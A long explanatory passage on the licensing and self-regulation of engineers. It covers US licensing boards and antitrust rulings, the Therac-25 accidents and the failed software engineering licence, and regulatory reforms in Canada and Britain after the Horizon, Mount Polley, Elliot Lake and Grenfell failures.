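### Allensworth's research on licensing boards

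Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has done the most thorough recent work on how boards behave. Her *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017) surveyed all 1,790 licensing boards in the United States, which regulate nearly a third of the country's workers. The law required about 85% of them to have a majority of members licensed in the occupation the board regulated.

For her later book, *The Licensing Racket*, Allensworth attended board meetings and drew on hundreds of hours of interviews. She found boards that kept out competitors while overlooking unethical conduct by licence holders. Even boards that wanted to discipline someone often lacked the resources to investigate. In an interview for Legal Talk Network's *The Licensing Racket Takes Aim at Professional Licensing in America* (2025), she said that lawyers regulate themselves even more than other professions do, since in those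 a legislature at least writes the basic statute and creates the board.

Her findings apply only partly to engineering. The 2017 survey included engineering boards, which also have a majority of insiders under NCEES's template. But her most disturbing examples of leniency involve doctors who kept or regained their licences after harming patients. These cases do not prove that engineering boards are equally forgiving, and the Missouri board was not. Engineering boards may, however, hear about fewer of the mistakes they ought to investigate, because a building's users rarely know who designed it, whereas patients usually know which doctor treated them.

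Allensworth thinks licensing makes sense for dangerous jobs that require professional judgment, according to Vanderbilt Law School. Structural engineering fits that description well. She would give boards more outside members, more money and stricter procedures. If that is not enough, she suggests that states consider replacing the boards with ordinary government decision-making.

### Bans on competition

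Professional societies can also misuse safety arguments. Until the 1970s, NSPE's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees with a potential client before the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. When the Justice Department sued, NSPE argued that competitive bidding would push engineers to offer low prices and then cut corners, endangering the public.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main federal antitrust law. The Court held that a private society could not suppress price competition on the ground that it was bad for the public, and that only a legislature could make that choice. It therefore did not have to decide whether low fees led to unsafe buildings.

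NSPE's worry was plausible, because a client who picks the cheapest engineer may get less checking, and the people who use the building bear the risk. Congress had accepted part of this reasoning in 1972, when it told federal agencies to choose engineers by their qualifications and then negotiate the price. But NSPE's ban also protected its members' incomes, and avoiding bids did not guarantee careful work. The Missouri Court of Appeals noted that owners did not normally choose members of a design team by bidding, and G.C.E. worked on the Hyatt for a fixed fee of $247,500.

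The Court's later ruling against ASME in the Hydrolevel case dealt with another private society. State licensing boards had more protection, because antitrust law generally does not apply to the actions of a state. Edlin and Haw, in *Cartels by Another Name*, questioned whether boards run by members of the trade deserved it. (Haw is Allensworth's earlier name.)

In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the Supreme Court limited licensing boards' immunity from antitrust law. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists. Dentists had complained to the board about teeth whitening in shops and salons. Most of the complaints were about low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop offering the service. By six votes to three, the Court held that a board controlled by active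 members of the occupation is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The dissenters thought a board created by the state was part of the state, whoever sat on it.

The case was about dentists, but the same rule applies to a board of practising engineers. It matters most when a board tries to drive unlicensed people out of a market. Punishing one negligent engineer has little effect on competition, so the ruling does not change most ordinary discipline.

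### A fine for criticising traffic lights

Oregon's engineering board misused its power against a critic rather than a competitor. In 2013 Mats Järlström's wife got a red-light camera ticket. Järlström, who had an electrical engineering degree from Sweden but no American licence, spent three years studying the standard formula for how long a yellow light should last. He found that it did not allow for drivers who have to slow down to turn.

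In September 2014 Järlström emailed the board to ask for help with his research. Two days later the board replied that he had broken the law by calling himself an engineer, according to *Järlström v. Aldridge* (U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, 2018). He kept discussing his ideas with journalists, officials and the physicist who had created the formula. In November 2016 the board fined him $500 for using the title and for presenting his criticism of the formula to the public.

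Järlström sued in April 2017. The board refunded the fine that August and eventually conceded that it had violated his right to free speech. The judge went further and struck down the state's control over the word "engineer" used alone. TechSpot's *Oregon engineer wins freedom of speech lawsuit* reports that she referred to the board's "history of overzealous enforcement actions". The board had fined Järlström for pointing out a real weakness in engineers' own methods. In 2020 the Institute of Transportation Engineers revised its guidance on yellow lights to account for turning drivers, as he had proposed.

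The ruling left most of the licensing law in place. OSBEELS's *Judge Issues Opinion and Order in U.S. District Court for Oregon* (2019) told the state's engineers that "professional engineer" and "registered engineer" were still protected titles, and that the court had found no fault with the rules on who may do engineering work. Hoke stresses the judge's distinction between people who speak for themselves and those who advise a client or employer on engineering. The board could still act against two other unlicensed men who had criticised public projects, because clients had engaged them to do it. The distinction is sensible, but it means that a community group opposing a dangerous project may need a licensed engineer to make its technical case.

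### The boards' defence

Engineers' organisations regard the Oregon case as an abuse that the courts corrected, not as an argument against licensing. NSPE's *Federal Court Ruling Preserves Professional Engineer Designation* emphasised what the ruling left in place, and its *Oregon Court Case Spawns Attempt to Dismantle PE Licensure* warned about efforts to use the case against licensing itself. The organisations are right on the narrow point, because a state can bar unqualified people from designing bridges while leaving everyone free to criticise bridge designs.

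The boards can also cite the Hyatt case against the charge that insiders always protect each other. Paul Munger, a civil engineer, chaired the Missouri board that revoked the licences. The board insisted on a duty that many engineers did not think they had. "Responsibility was delegated [at the Hyatt] but not really picked up," Munger said, as quoted in his obituary in the engineering trade magazine ENR, *Paul Munger, Hyatt Walkway Collapse Investigator and Design License Arbiter, Dies at 82*.

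Boards also catch impostors. ENR's *Florida Board* reports that the state's board accused an unlicensed man of forging the signature of his father, a licensed engineer who died in 2018, on hundreds of inspection reports. The inspections covered plumbing, electrical and mechanical systems in two large counties, and licensed engineers had to repeat some of them. Without a licensing law, clients would have had more trouble telling whether the inspector was qualified, and the state would have had less power to stop him. But the case began only because a contractor or public agency noticed something wrong with the reports and complained about his father.

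## Software engineering: a licence offered and withdrawn, 1968 to 2026

An American usually needs a licence to seal the wiring plans for a hospital, but not to write the software that controls the hospital's radiation machine. Some computer scientists have wanted to change this for decades.

In October 1968 NATO's Science Committee brought about 50 computing experts to Garmisch, in West Germany, to discuss why large programs so often arrived late and full of errors. The organisers called the conference "Software Engineering", a term already in occasional use. They meant the name as a provocation, because it implied that programmers lacked the theory and discipline of established engineers. Parnas, a computer scientist who favours licensing, recalls in *Software Engineering* (2021) that the people who introduced the term hoped to earn the good reputation of professional engineers by making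 trustworthy products. He thinks most of them would agree that this has not happened.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, killing at least three of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

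The machine had two modes. For shallow tumours it fired a weak beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target to make X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam fired while the turntable was in the electron position, neither the target nor the filter would be in place to weaken it.

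In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that she had meant "e" for electrons, and went back to correct it. By then the software had begun setting the magnets that steer the beam, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for corrections throughout, but it stopped checking after the first magnet. The operator typed quickly and finished before the eight seconds were up. One part of the program registered her correction and moved the turntable to the electron position, while another part left the beam at X-ray strength. The screen showed "beam ready", and she turned the beam on.

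The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a reading that the patient had received too little radiation. Therac-25s often stopped for harmless reasons, up to 40 times a day at one clinic, so the operator pressed the key to proceed and the beam hit him again. She could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed 180. He died five months later. Within three weeks of his accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died.

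A different fault caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington. A counter in the program repeatedly rolled over from 255 to zero, and at zero the program skipped a check on the turntable's position.

An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same fault as the machine in Tyler but did not hurt anyone. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it. The students' odd corrections at the keyboard triggered the fault, but separate protective circuits kept the beam from firing. AECL had left many of these hardware safeguards out of the Therac-25 because its software could do the same checks.

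One person had written that software over several years. When lawyers questioned AECL's employees, none could describe the programmer's education or experience. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without giving a justification.

AECL was slow to accept that its machine was at fault. After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, a hospital physicist asked whether the machine could have caused it, and AECL's engineers replied that it could not. After the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It modified the switch and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. In November 1985 Canada's radiation regulator asked for further changes, including a separate hardware interlock, but AECL had not made them when the Tyler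 accidents happened. In February 1986 AECL told the hospital in Yakima that the machine could not have burned its patient and that apparently no similar injuries had occurred elsewhere.

Fritz Hager, the physicist at the Tyler hospital, found the cause of the two accidents there. He worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will, then told AECL that fast typing triggered it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986 and demanded a plan to correct it. In February 1987, after the last overdose, American and Canadian regulators told hospitals to stop using it for routine treatment. AECL submitted its final plan that July and added hardware safeguards.

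Leveson and Turner warn against assuming that correcting a few lines of code would have made the Therac-25 safe, since almost any complex program can behave unexpectedly. The Therac-20's circuits protected patients from a software error that nobody yet knew about, which an exam for programmers could not have done. A licensed engineer in responsible charge might still have objected when AECL left those circuits out of the Therac-25, or refused to accept a safety analysis that ignored the software. Better reporting would also have helped. American hospitals had no duty to report such injuries to the FDA until Congress changed the law in 1990, and most users learned of the accidents from one another.

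### Leveson's comparison with steam

In her 1992 essay on boilers, which IEEE PSES later reprinted, Nancy Leveson argued that software was repeating the history of high-pressure steam. Computer hardware had improved faster than the methods for writing software, just as steam engines had improved faster than boilers. Engineers had fitted boilers with safety valves and lead plugs before they understood why boilers exploded, and the explosions continued. Owners and operators got most of the blame, and few people criticised the designers.

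Leveson compared the lead plug to a software practice at some aircraft makers, which had several teams write the same program separately so that the computer could take a majority vote among the results. Engineers had borrowed this idea from hardware, where parts wear out at random. But experiments had cast doubt on the assumption that separate teams make independent mistakes.

Her model was Elihu Thomson, an electrical inventor of the 1880s who thought high voltages were dangerous and designed safety devices for them. She did not want to hold computers back, as Watt had tried to hold back high-pressure steam. She also admired simplicity. A Canadian utility's program for shutting down a nuclear reactor had about 6,000 lines, few enough for engineers to check mathematically as well as by testing. The equivalent British system, for the Sizewell B reactor, had 100,000 lines.

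Leveson was cautious about standards. She argued that a standard requiring a particular method soon goes out of date, and that nobody had shown that most software methods worked. Manufacturers might also write the standard to suit their own products, or do no more than it required. She preferred standards that set general criteria and left the choice of method to competent people who took personal responsibility for it. She pointed out that many government projects required a professional engineer in posts such as lead engineer, but had no similar requirement for the software engineers beside them. She warned that "the government will step in and do it for us" if the profession did not set minimum levels of competence itself.

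That prediction has mostly failed. Governments have regulated some products that contain software, such as medical devices and aircraft, but have seldom restricted who may write it. Software also differs from boilers in an important way. An inspector could learn a good deal about a boiler's safety from a pressure test, but software has no such test, because a program that works perfectly for a slow typist may kill a patient when the typist is fast.

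Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, looked back after thirty years and found that companies were still replacing hardware safeguards with software. She thought the FDA had responded impressively once it understood the accidents, but that its later regulation of medical software was weak. She also argued that nearly all software accidents come from flawed requirements, where the program meets its specification but the specification is dangerous. Boeing's MCAS fits this description, since Boeing designed it to rely on one sensor. An exam in programming would do little about such failures, because the people who write the requirements would need the training, and many of them are not programmers.

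Her example of success was the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies submarines and accepts only verifiable evidence, not estimated probabilities. The Navy had been losing a submarine about every three years before it created the programme in 1963, and in the next 54 years it lost none that SUBSAFE had certified. Other improvements in submarines may explain part of that record. SUBSAFE checks the vessel and the evidence for its safety, so its record supports certifying products more than licensing people.

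### Texas asks for an exam

In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognised software engineering as a branch of engineering it would license. No exam in the subject existed, so the board relied on experience. According to *You need a license to touch that (revised 18 years on)*, a blog post by the software company Black Marble, applicants needed nine references and 16 years of engineering experience. Twelve years were enough with an accredited degree, and six with a doctorate.

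The Texas board asked two computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help it design an exam. The societies had been working together since 1993 to make software engineering a profession, and in 1999 they published a joint code of ethics. Its summary, the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice (Short Version)*, commits software engineers to making their work "a beneficial and respected profession". Under the full code, they may approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is safe. But the societies could not stop anyone who broke the code from writing software.

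ACM's governing council came out against licensing in May 1999. In June 2000 it left the joint committee, which it thought had become too concerned with helping Texas. It gave two main reasons for opposing licensing. The first was that the exams for professional engineers tested subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and studying these would take time away from what programmers needed to know. The second was that the public would take a licence as an official guarantee that its holder could produce reliable software, and nobody yet knew enough to guarantee that.

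Leveson was on ACM's side. She and the computer scientist John Knight led its task force on software that can endanger lives, and they explained its unanimous conclusion in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002). They thought licensing would do little for public safety because the industrial exemption would cover almost everyone who wrote dangerous software. Consultants would need a licence, but employees of a company like AECL would not.

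They also found no agreed body of knowledge to test. An IEEE committee was trying to compile one, but it had deliberately left out the skills that safety-critical software requires. Even a good exam would be hard to keep current, because updating one typically took three years. Most states also issued a general engineering licence and left engineers to judge which branches they were competent to practise. A licensed bridge designer could therefore have legally approved the software for a radiation machine, though the designer might have been disciplined afterwards.

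The task force also worried about lawsuits. American courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against programmers because programming was not a licensed profession. If programmers were licensed, they might have to follow whatever practices juries and insurers preferred. This concern about bad rules is reasonable, but it also gives programmers a reason to prefer a system in which injured people cannot sue them for malpractice.

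### Parnas's case for a licence

Supporters of licensing replied that many failures came from ignoring simple design principles that the field already accepted. In the 2021 article, Parnas agrees with ACM that nobody will ever settle on a body of knowledge for software. There is too much to know, it changes too fast, and much of it concerns particular tools. He would instead test a short list of lasting capabilities, such as applying basic design principles.

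The other half of the proposal is what Parnas calls "demand-side legislation", a law that only licensed people may supply certain products. States already have such laws for public buildings, and without one a software licence is close to useless. Such a law would answer the task force's objection based on the industrial exemption, which applies only to the existing statutes. A legislature could remove the exemption for software that controls radiation machines and keep it for games.

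The early history of engineering licences also weakens ACM's argument that a licence has to wait for an agreed body of knowledge. States licensed engineers for decades before they had a national exam. But many of the early exams were so easy that a licence proved little, which is what ACM feared. Parnas concedes that the software field has not agreed on a list of capabilities, and that this has made it impossible for licensing authorities to do their job. On the evidence of the time, ACM was right that Texas could not have tested for the ability to write safe software. But this was a weaker reason for leaving the committee, since somebody had to work out what such a test would contain.

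### The software exam, 2013 to 2019

Texas and the IEEE Computer Society continued without ACM. In August 2009 NCEES approved work on a national exam, after ten licensing boards wrote letters of support. According to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), the Texas board, NSPE and two IEEE organisations developed the exam. Candidates first sat it in 2013.

By early 2018, NCEES had offered the software engineering licensing exam five times, to a total of 81 candidates, or about 16 a year. Another 19 had registered for April 2018. The United States had more than a million software developers at the time. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates at two sittings in a row. In February 2018, its directors decided to drop the software exam after a last sitting in April 2019.

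One obstacle was the general Fundamentals exam, which candidates had to pass first. IEEE-USA noted that many competent software engineers lacked the background for it. Software engineers who could pass it still had another route to a licence, the computer engineering exam, which includes some software design.

The low number of candidates is weak evidence about whether a software exam could improve safety. Most programmers didn't legally need a licence and their employers didn't ask for one, so they had little reason to spend years qualifying. The task force had predicted this in 2002. A mandatory licence would have attracted far more candidates, whatever the exam's quality.

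### Does reading a code of ethics change decisions?

Without a licence, a code of ethics has to work mainly by persuasion. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does, using ACM's general code for computing professionals, revised that year, rather than the 1999 joint code.

The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, most of them over 40. Each participant imagined starting work as a lead developer at a new company. The researchers told about half the participants that the company's culture rested on ACM's code, showed them a short version of it, and linked to the full text. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, many based on questions programmers had posted online,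 and for each one chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between participants who had seen the code of ethics and those who had not on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the company's cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code (43%) were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not (38%).

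The study could easily have missed a modest effect, because with groups of that size it would usually fail to detect a change of less than about 27 percentage points in the answers to one dilemma. Participants reported what they would do, which may differ from how they would act at work, and many might have preferred an action that wasn't on the list. The comparison group had also been told about strong ethical standards, which may have reduced the difference between the groups. A brief look at a code probably doesn't change many decisions, but the experiment provides little evidence about a code that people study for years, or one they can lose their licence for breaking.

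A more encouraging follow-up result was that none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but what happened to a real company may persuade students more than a list of principles does.

### Canada's reserved title

From the start, Canada had more control over the use of the word "engineer" than most American states did. In the 1990s the computer science department at a university in Newfoundland started a programme in "software engineering", and the engineering regulators objected that students might think it led to a licence. The computer scientists defended their academic freedom, and the disagreement became a national legal dispute.

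By 2002 Canada had two systems for accrediting software engineering degrees, only one of which counted towards a licence. Ontario had licensed about 300 engineers who specialised in software. Most of the software engineers whom the provinces licensed came from other branches of engineering, and few had trained in computer science. Parnas, who supported licensing, worried that many of them did not know enough about software.

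In December 2023 Alberta's legislature let people call themselves software engineers without a licence. Technology companies had complained that they could not advertise for software engineers as their American competitors did. The province's engineering regulator had taken one of them, Jobber, to court for using the title, but in November a judge refused to order Jobber to stop, having found no clear breach of the law that might harm the public.

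Engineers' organisations argued that the change would confuse the public. But a reserved title gives the public little protection, because few people choose the programmers who write the software they depend on. Companies could also already hire the same people as "software developers". Alberta's retreat was a defeat for the regulator, but it probably had very little effect on safety.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

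In 1999, Britain's Post Office started installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed that money was missing when it was not, and the Post Office demanded that the subpostmasters who ran the branches make up the difference. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, most of which the Post Office had prosecuted itself. Some of those convicted went to prison. A public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

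Fujitsu's staff knew that Horizon had bugs and that they themselves could change a branch's accounts remotely. The Post Office nevertheless told courts that the system was reliable. English judges presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, which a subpostmaster had little chance of finding. The American steamboat law of 1838 had instead put the burden of proof on the owner. In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's faults could and did cause false shortfalls. Parliament quashed hundreds of the resulting convictions by statute in May 2024.

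That year BCS, a professional body formerly named the British Computer Society, called for people in critical technology jobs to join a professional register and answer to an independent code of conduct. BCS runs such registers, so it stood to gain members as well as influence. Registration was still voluntary in 2026.

A licence might have given Fujitsu's engineers a personal duty to correct what the Post Office was telling the courts, and some protection for doing so. But the Post Office's lawyers already had such a duty, as members of one of the oldest licensed professions, which has rules against misleading a court. The prosecutions still went on for years, so a licence for programmers might not have stopped them either. The solicitors' regulator has since opened more than 20 investigations.

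### Why no licence followed

Software often hurts people one at a time and in different places. The Therac-25 injured six patients in four cities over 19 months, while its maker assured hospitals that nothing similar had happened elsewhere. In *A Fire Code for Software?*, on a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2018) mentioned a possible estimate of 200 people killed or permanently injured each year, and thought that nobody would notice unless it all happened at once. The number is little more than hearsay, but Jones is right that scattered injuries attract less attention. Inattention cannot be the whole explanation for the lack of a licence, however, because the 737 MAX crashes and Horizon were front-page news and did not lead to one either.

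Legislators and regulators also had more direct remedies. The FDA could make AECL change its machine, and Congress could change how the government certified aircraft. Both measures applied to the company that controlled the design, whereas a licence would have applied to only some of its employees.

Most states had licensed engineers without any local disaster, because engineers campaigned for the laws. This may be the most important difference from software engineering. The largest society of computer scientists campaigned against a licence, and no comparable group of programmers campaigned for one. Programmers were in such demand that they had little need to keep competitors out, and their employers did not want to make hiring harder. A new law in one state also did not put pressure on other states to follow, as the early engineering laws had, because a programmer in Ohio could sell software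 in Texas without anyone's permission.

Software also had no obvious stage at which to require an engineer's signature. A city can refuse a building permit until a licensed engineer seals the plans, but most software goes on sale without government review. Software in medical devices and aircraft is an exception, since companies must usually satisfy a regulator before they sell these products. The FDA or the FAA could ask for a licensed software engineer's seal at that point, without requiring every programmer to hold a licence.

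## Governments take powers back: Canada and Britain, 2012 to 2026

Canada's engineering licence is one of the strongest in the world. Provincial laws reserve engineering work for licence holders. Engineers largely elect and fund the regulator in each province, which grants and revokes licences. Only Ontario has an exemption for industry similar to the American one. If self-regulation works anywhere, it should work in Canada, but in the 2010s it ran into serious trouble in three provinces.

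### Quebec: licensed engineers in a cartel

During the 2000s, large engineering firms in Montreal divided much of the city's design work among themselves instead of competing for it, and paid money to a municipal political party. Some city staff took bribes from contractors. A public inquiry under Justice France Charbonneau spent four years and 45 million Canadian dollars investigating Quebec's construction industry. In November 2015 she concluded that corruption was "much more widespread and deeply rooted than we could have thought", as Parsons (2015) reported in an editorial for a trade magazine. Parsons also stressed that the scandal involved only a few individual engineers.

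Rigged contracts mainly waste public money, but an engineer who takes a contractor's bribes also has a reason to overlook the contractor's bad work. The scheme is a problem for Michael Davis's argument that engineers can count on one another to refuse, because an engineer in Montreal who refused to take part could expect the other firms to continue it and divide up the work.

The Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec (OIQ), which licenses the province's engineers, punished some of those involved. It struck one city employee off its roll for ten years for taking bribes, and two engineers at the firm BPR for 18 months, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Discipline for Quebec engineers continues* (2016). But most of these penalties came after witnesses had publicly described the scheme to the inquiry.

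In July 2016 the government put the OIQ under trusteeship. Quebec's Professional Code allows this when a profession's regulator is short of money or fails to carry out its legal duties. According to the government's decree, the inquiry had exposed problems in how the OIQ supervised engineers and governed itself. The Office des professions is the government agency that oversees all the province's professional regulators. It had been following the OIQ closely since 2014, and the government relied on its advice, according to Cabinet de la ministre de la Justice's *Un accompagnement accru afin d'assurer une meilleure gouvernance de l'Ordre des ingénieurs* (2016).

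Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Quebec engineering licensing body put under trusteeship* (2016) described the trusteeship as the loss of the engineers' right to govern themselves. They did lose that right for a while, though the elected president, Kathy Baig, stayed in office while three government appointees guided the board's decisions. The Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec (2016) was disappointed because it had already spent a year on reforms.

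In 2017 Quebec also changed the law for all its professions, raising the maximum fine for each disciplinary offence from $12,500 to $62,500 and letting regulators' investigators grant immunity to professionals who reported colleagues. Charbonneau had also wanted the regulators to have power over engineering firms, which makes sense given that firms had organised the scheme, but the law left that out.

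The government announced the end of the trusteeship in February 2019. Baig had argued in an open letter that the OIQ was ready, citing faster discipline and much better finances, according to Engineers Canada's *Government of Quebec lifts OIQ trusteeship*. These are real improvements, but the evidence comes from the OIQ, which was asking for its powers back. Discipline for the old scheme went on for years, and the OIQ eventually revoked the licence of a former Groupe SM executive and fined him $50,000 for tolerating contract-sharing between 2002 and 2009, according to CTV News' *Engineer's licence revoked after Charbonneau Commission scandal*.

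### British Columbia: who hires the expert

On August 4, 2014, a dam holding back waste at the Mount Polley copper and gold mine gave way. About 25 million cubic metres of water and mine waste escaped, much of it into nearby lakes, but nobody died. A panel of three engineers reported in January 2015 that the dam stood on a layer of weak clay that its designers had not allowed for. The dam's steep outer slope made the failure more likely. The panel thought more government inspections would not have helped, because the clay was hidden and there were no visible warning signs.

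In 2016 the province revised its mining code to require independent review boards for such dams. The engineers' regulator published guidance on how to investigate the ground beneath them. Both measures directly addressed what had gone wrong.

The larger reform was less directly connected to the dam. British Columbia had come to depend on a system it called professional reliance, in which companies hired their own experts to study proposed projects and then monitor them (Squamish Chief, *Province wraps up review of natural resource project regulation system*). The province's auditor general, Carol Bellringer, found that the government did not properly oversee these experts or their reports. After the 2017 election, the Green Party made reform a condition of supporting a minority government (The Northern Miner, *Gov't commissioned review condemns BC's 'professional reliance' model*).

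The resulting review, Haddock's *Final Report of the Review of Professional Reliance in Natural Resource Decision-Making* (2018), made 121 recommendations. The first two were for a government office to oversee the professional regulators and a single law to govern them. The Business Council of British Columbia objected in *Professional Reliance Review Report Provides Solutions Looking for a Problem* (2018) that the review went beyond assessing how professionals performed. Gelowitz, the head of the foresters' regulator, pointed out in *Professional Foresters respond to government review on professional reliance* (2018) that the review's own audits had found that all five regulators complied with their legislation.

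Gelowitz's point is fair but limited, because even when a regulator follows its statute perfectly, a mining company can still choose and pay the expert whose report the government relies on.

British Columbia's legislature passed the Professional Governance Act in autumn 2018, and it took effect in February 2021. A superintendent appointed by the government can now audit the regulators and give them directions. Professionals must report colleagues whose work threatens serious harm, and the law protects them from retaliation for doing so. Engineering firms need a permit as well as licensed staff, a step Quebec had not taken. Engineers still elect seven of the eleven members of their regulator's governing council, and the government appoints the other four.

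The Act also extended self-regulation. According to the Office of the Superintendent of Professional Governance's *Reference materials*, people now need a licence to practise certain professions. For some of these, such as agrology, the law had previously restricted only the use of the professional title. The Act gives experts more protection against pressure from clients, but companies still hire and pay the experts.

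The engineers' regulator took until 2022 to finish its disciplinary cases over Mount Polley. Two senior engineers had to pay more than $200,000 in fines and costs between them. Prosecutors charged the companies in December 2024, more than ten years after the dam failed.

### Ontario: a mall roof and a critical review

The rooftop car park of the Algo Centre Mall in Elliot Lake had leaked for more than thirty years, and salty water had corroded the steel underneath. On June 23, 2012, part of it fell into the mall and killed two women. Several engineers had examined the building over the years, and the last one called it structurally sound weeks before the collapse. He had lost the right to practise on his own after an earlier disciplinary case. A licensed colleague signed his report, and he then altered it at the owner's request without telling the colleague. A judge acquitted him of criminal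 negligence in 2017.

Paul Bélanger, who led the public inquiry, reported in October 2014 that owners, officials and engineers had all failed. His recommendations to Professional Engineers Ontario (PEO), the province's regulator, included a standard for inspecting existing buildings, compulsory continuing education, and easier public access to disciplinary records. All three address the engineers' failures better than a harder entrance exam would, because those failures came decades after the engineers qualified.

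PEO then commissioned an outside review from Britain's Professional Standards Authority, which oversees health regulators. *A review of the regulatory performance of Professional Engineers Ontario* (Cayton, Webb and Williams, 2019) praised the engineers who volunteer for PEO and made 15 recommendations. The Ontario Society of Professional Engineers (OSPE), which represents engineers' interests but does not regulate them, reported in *Independent Regulatory Review finds weaknesses in Ontario engineering licensing and registration* that the review had found weaknesses in PEO's work, including how it licensed engineers. PEO's council voted unanimously to draw up a plan in response.

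PEO made continuing education compulsory from January 2023, more than eight years after Bélanger asked for it. Ontario had been the last province without such a requirement. The inquiry may not have been the main reason for the change, since OSPE had warned that an international engineering alliance would exclude Canada unless Ontario acted. PEO reported that its council voted in March 2023 to drop the rule that applicants must have Canadian work experience. A 2021 provincial law had all but required this. The old rule kept out immigrant engineers, much like the citizenship requirement for doctors that Milton Friedman had criticised.

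OSPE's *Proposed amendments to the Professional Engineers Act under Bill 139* (2024) called PEO "an ineffective regulator" and said that the 2019 review had uncovered alarming problems with its governance. But PEO's *Action Plan to Implement* (2019) states that the review did not assess governance. The two organisations compete for influence over the same engineers, so some scepticism about both is reasonable. Still, OSPE was asking the legislature to control PEO more tightly, which is unusual for a group that advocates for the profession.

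### Grenfell Tower and the missing profession

In Britain anyone may call themselves an engineer. "Chartered Engineer" is a protected title, but it works as a certification rather than a licence. Fire engineers, who plan how a building will resist fire and how people will get out, needed no licence either.

On June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, spread to the outside of the building and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, concluded that all the deaths were avoidable.

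The refurbishment had fire engineers, from the consultancy Exova. In a draft fire safety strategy, Exova stated that the work would not worsen the spread of fire over the outside of the tower, subject to confirmation in a later version, which it never produced. The inquiry held that Exova bore considerable responsibility for the tower's dangerous condition. It also found that fire engineering had no consistent formal entry requirements, and that many others in the building industry did not understand the role of fire engineers.

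The inquiry criticized the people who certified products at least as strongly. The manufacturer of the panels had hidden bad test results from the market, and the inquiry blamed much of its success in hiding them on the incompetence of the British Board of Agrément, a private body that certifies building products for a fee. The board had issued a misleading certificate for the panels. This kind of certification was closer to industry self-regulation than to a profession regulating its members. But government oversight also failed. The local council's building inspectors approved the refurbishment, and the responsible ministry had known about the danger of such cladding for years.

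When the inquiry reported, more than seven years after the fire, nobody had faced criminal charges over the refurbishment, and police had been waiting for its findings. No licensing board could act in the meantime, because fire engineers did not need a licence to practise.

### Britain's new rules so far

Parliament had already passed the Building Safety Act in 2022, which created a Building Safety Regulator. Developers need the regulator's approval before they start building a residential tower of at least seven storeys or 18 metres, and again before anyone moves in. New building regulations also require clients to take steps to make sure the people they hire are competent. RICS, the surveyors' professional body, has reminded its members that these rules cover all building work that needs approval, not only towers. Building inspectors now have to pass a competence assessment and register,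 which amounts to a licence.

For designers and builders, though, the competence rules differ from a licence because they leave each client to judge competence, which many clients cannot do. The rules still make it harder for a client to hire the cheapest firm without asking about its competence.

The inquiry also recommended that the law protect the profession of fire engineer and that an independent body regulate it. The government accepted this, and in December 2025 it promised in *Next steps on fire engineering profession reform* (2025) to reserve both the title and the work for registered people. The government was following the Fire Engineers Advisory Panel (2025), a group of practitioners and academics that had set out what a competent fire engineer should know. All existing fire engineers will have to prove their competence, however long they have practised, which is the kind of test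 many distinguished American engineers refused in the 1930s.

Progress has been slow. The table compares some of the inquiry's recommendations with the position in UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026).

| The inquiry's recommendation | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Protect and regulate fire engineers by law | Legislation promised; a transitional board is advising |
| Require a registered fire engineer's safety strategy for every high-risk building | Under review; depends on training more fire engineers |
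| License the main contractors on high-risk buildings | Scheme in development; a call for evidence closed in August |
| Make fire risk assessors prove their competence | Consultation closed in June; response due by the end of the year |
| Have the new construction regulator certify products | Declined; private certifiers to face stricter oversight |

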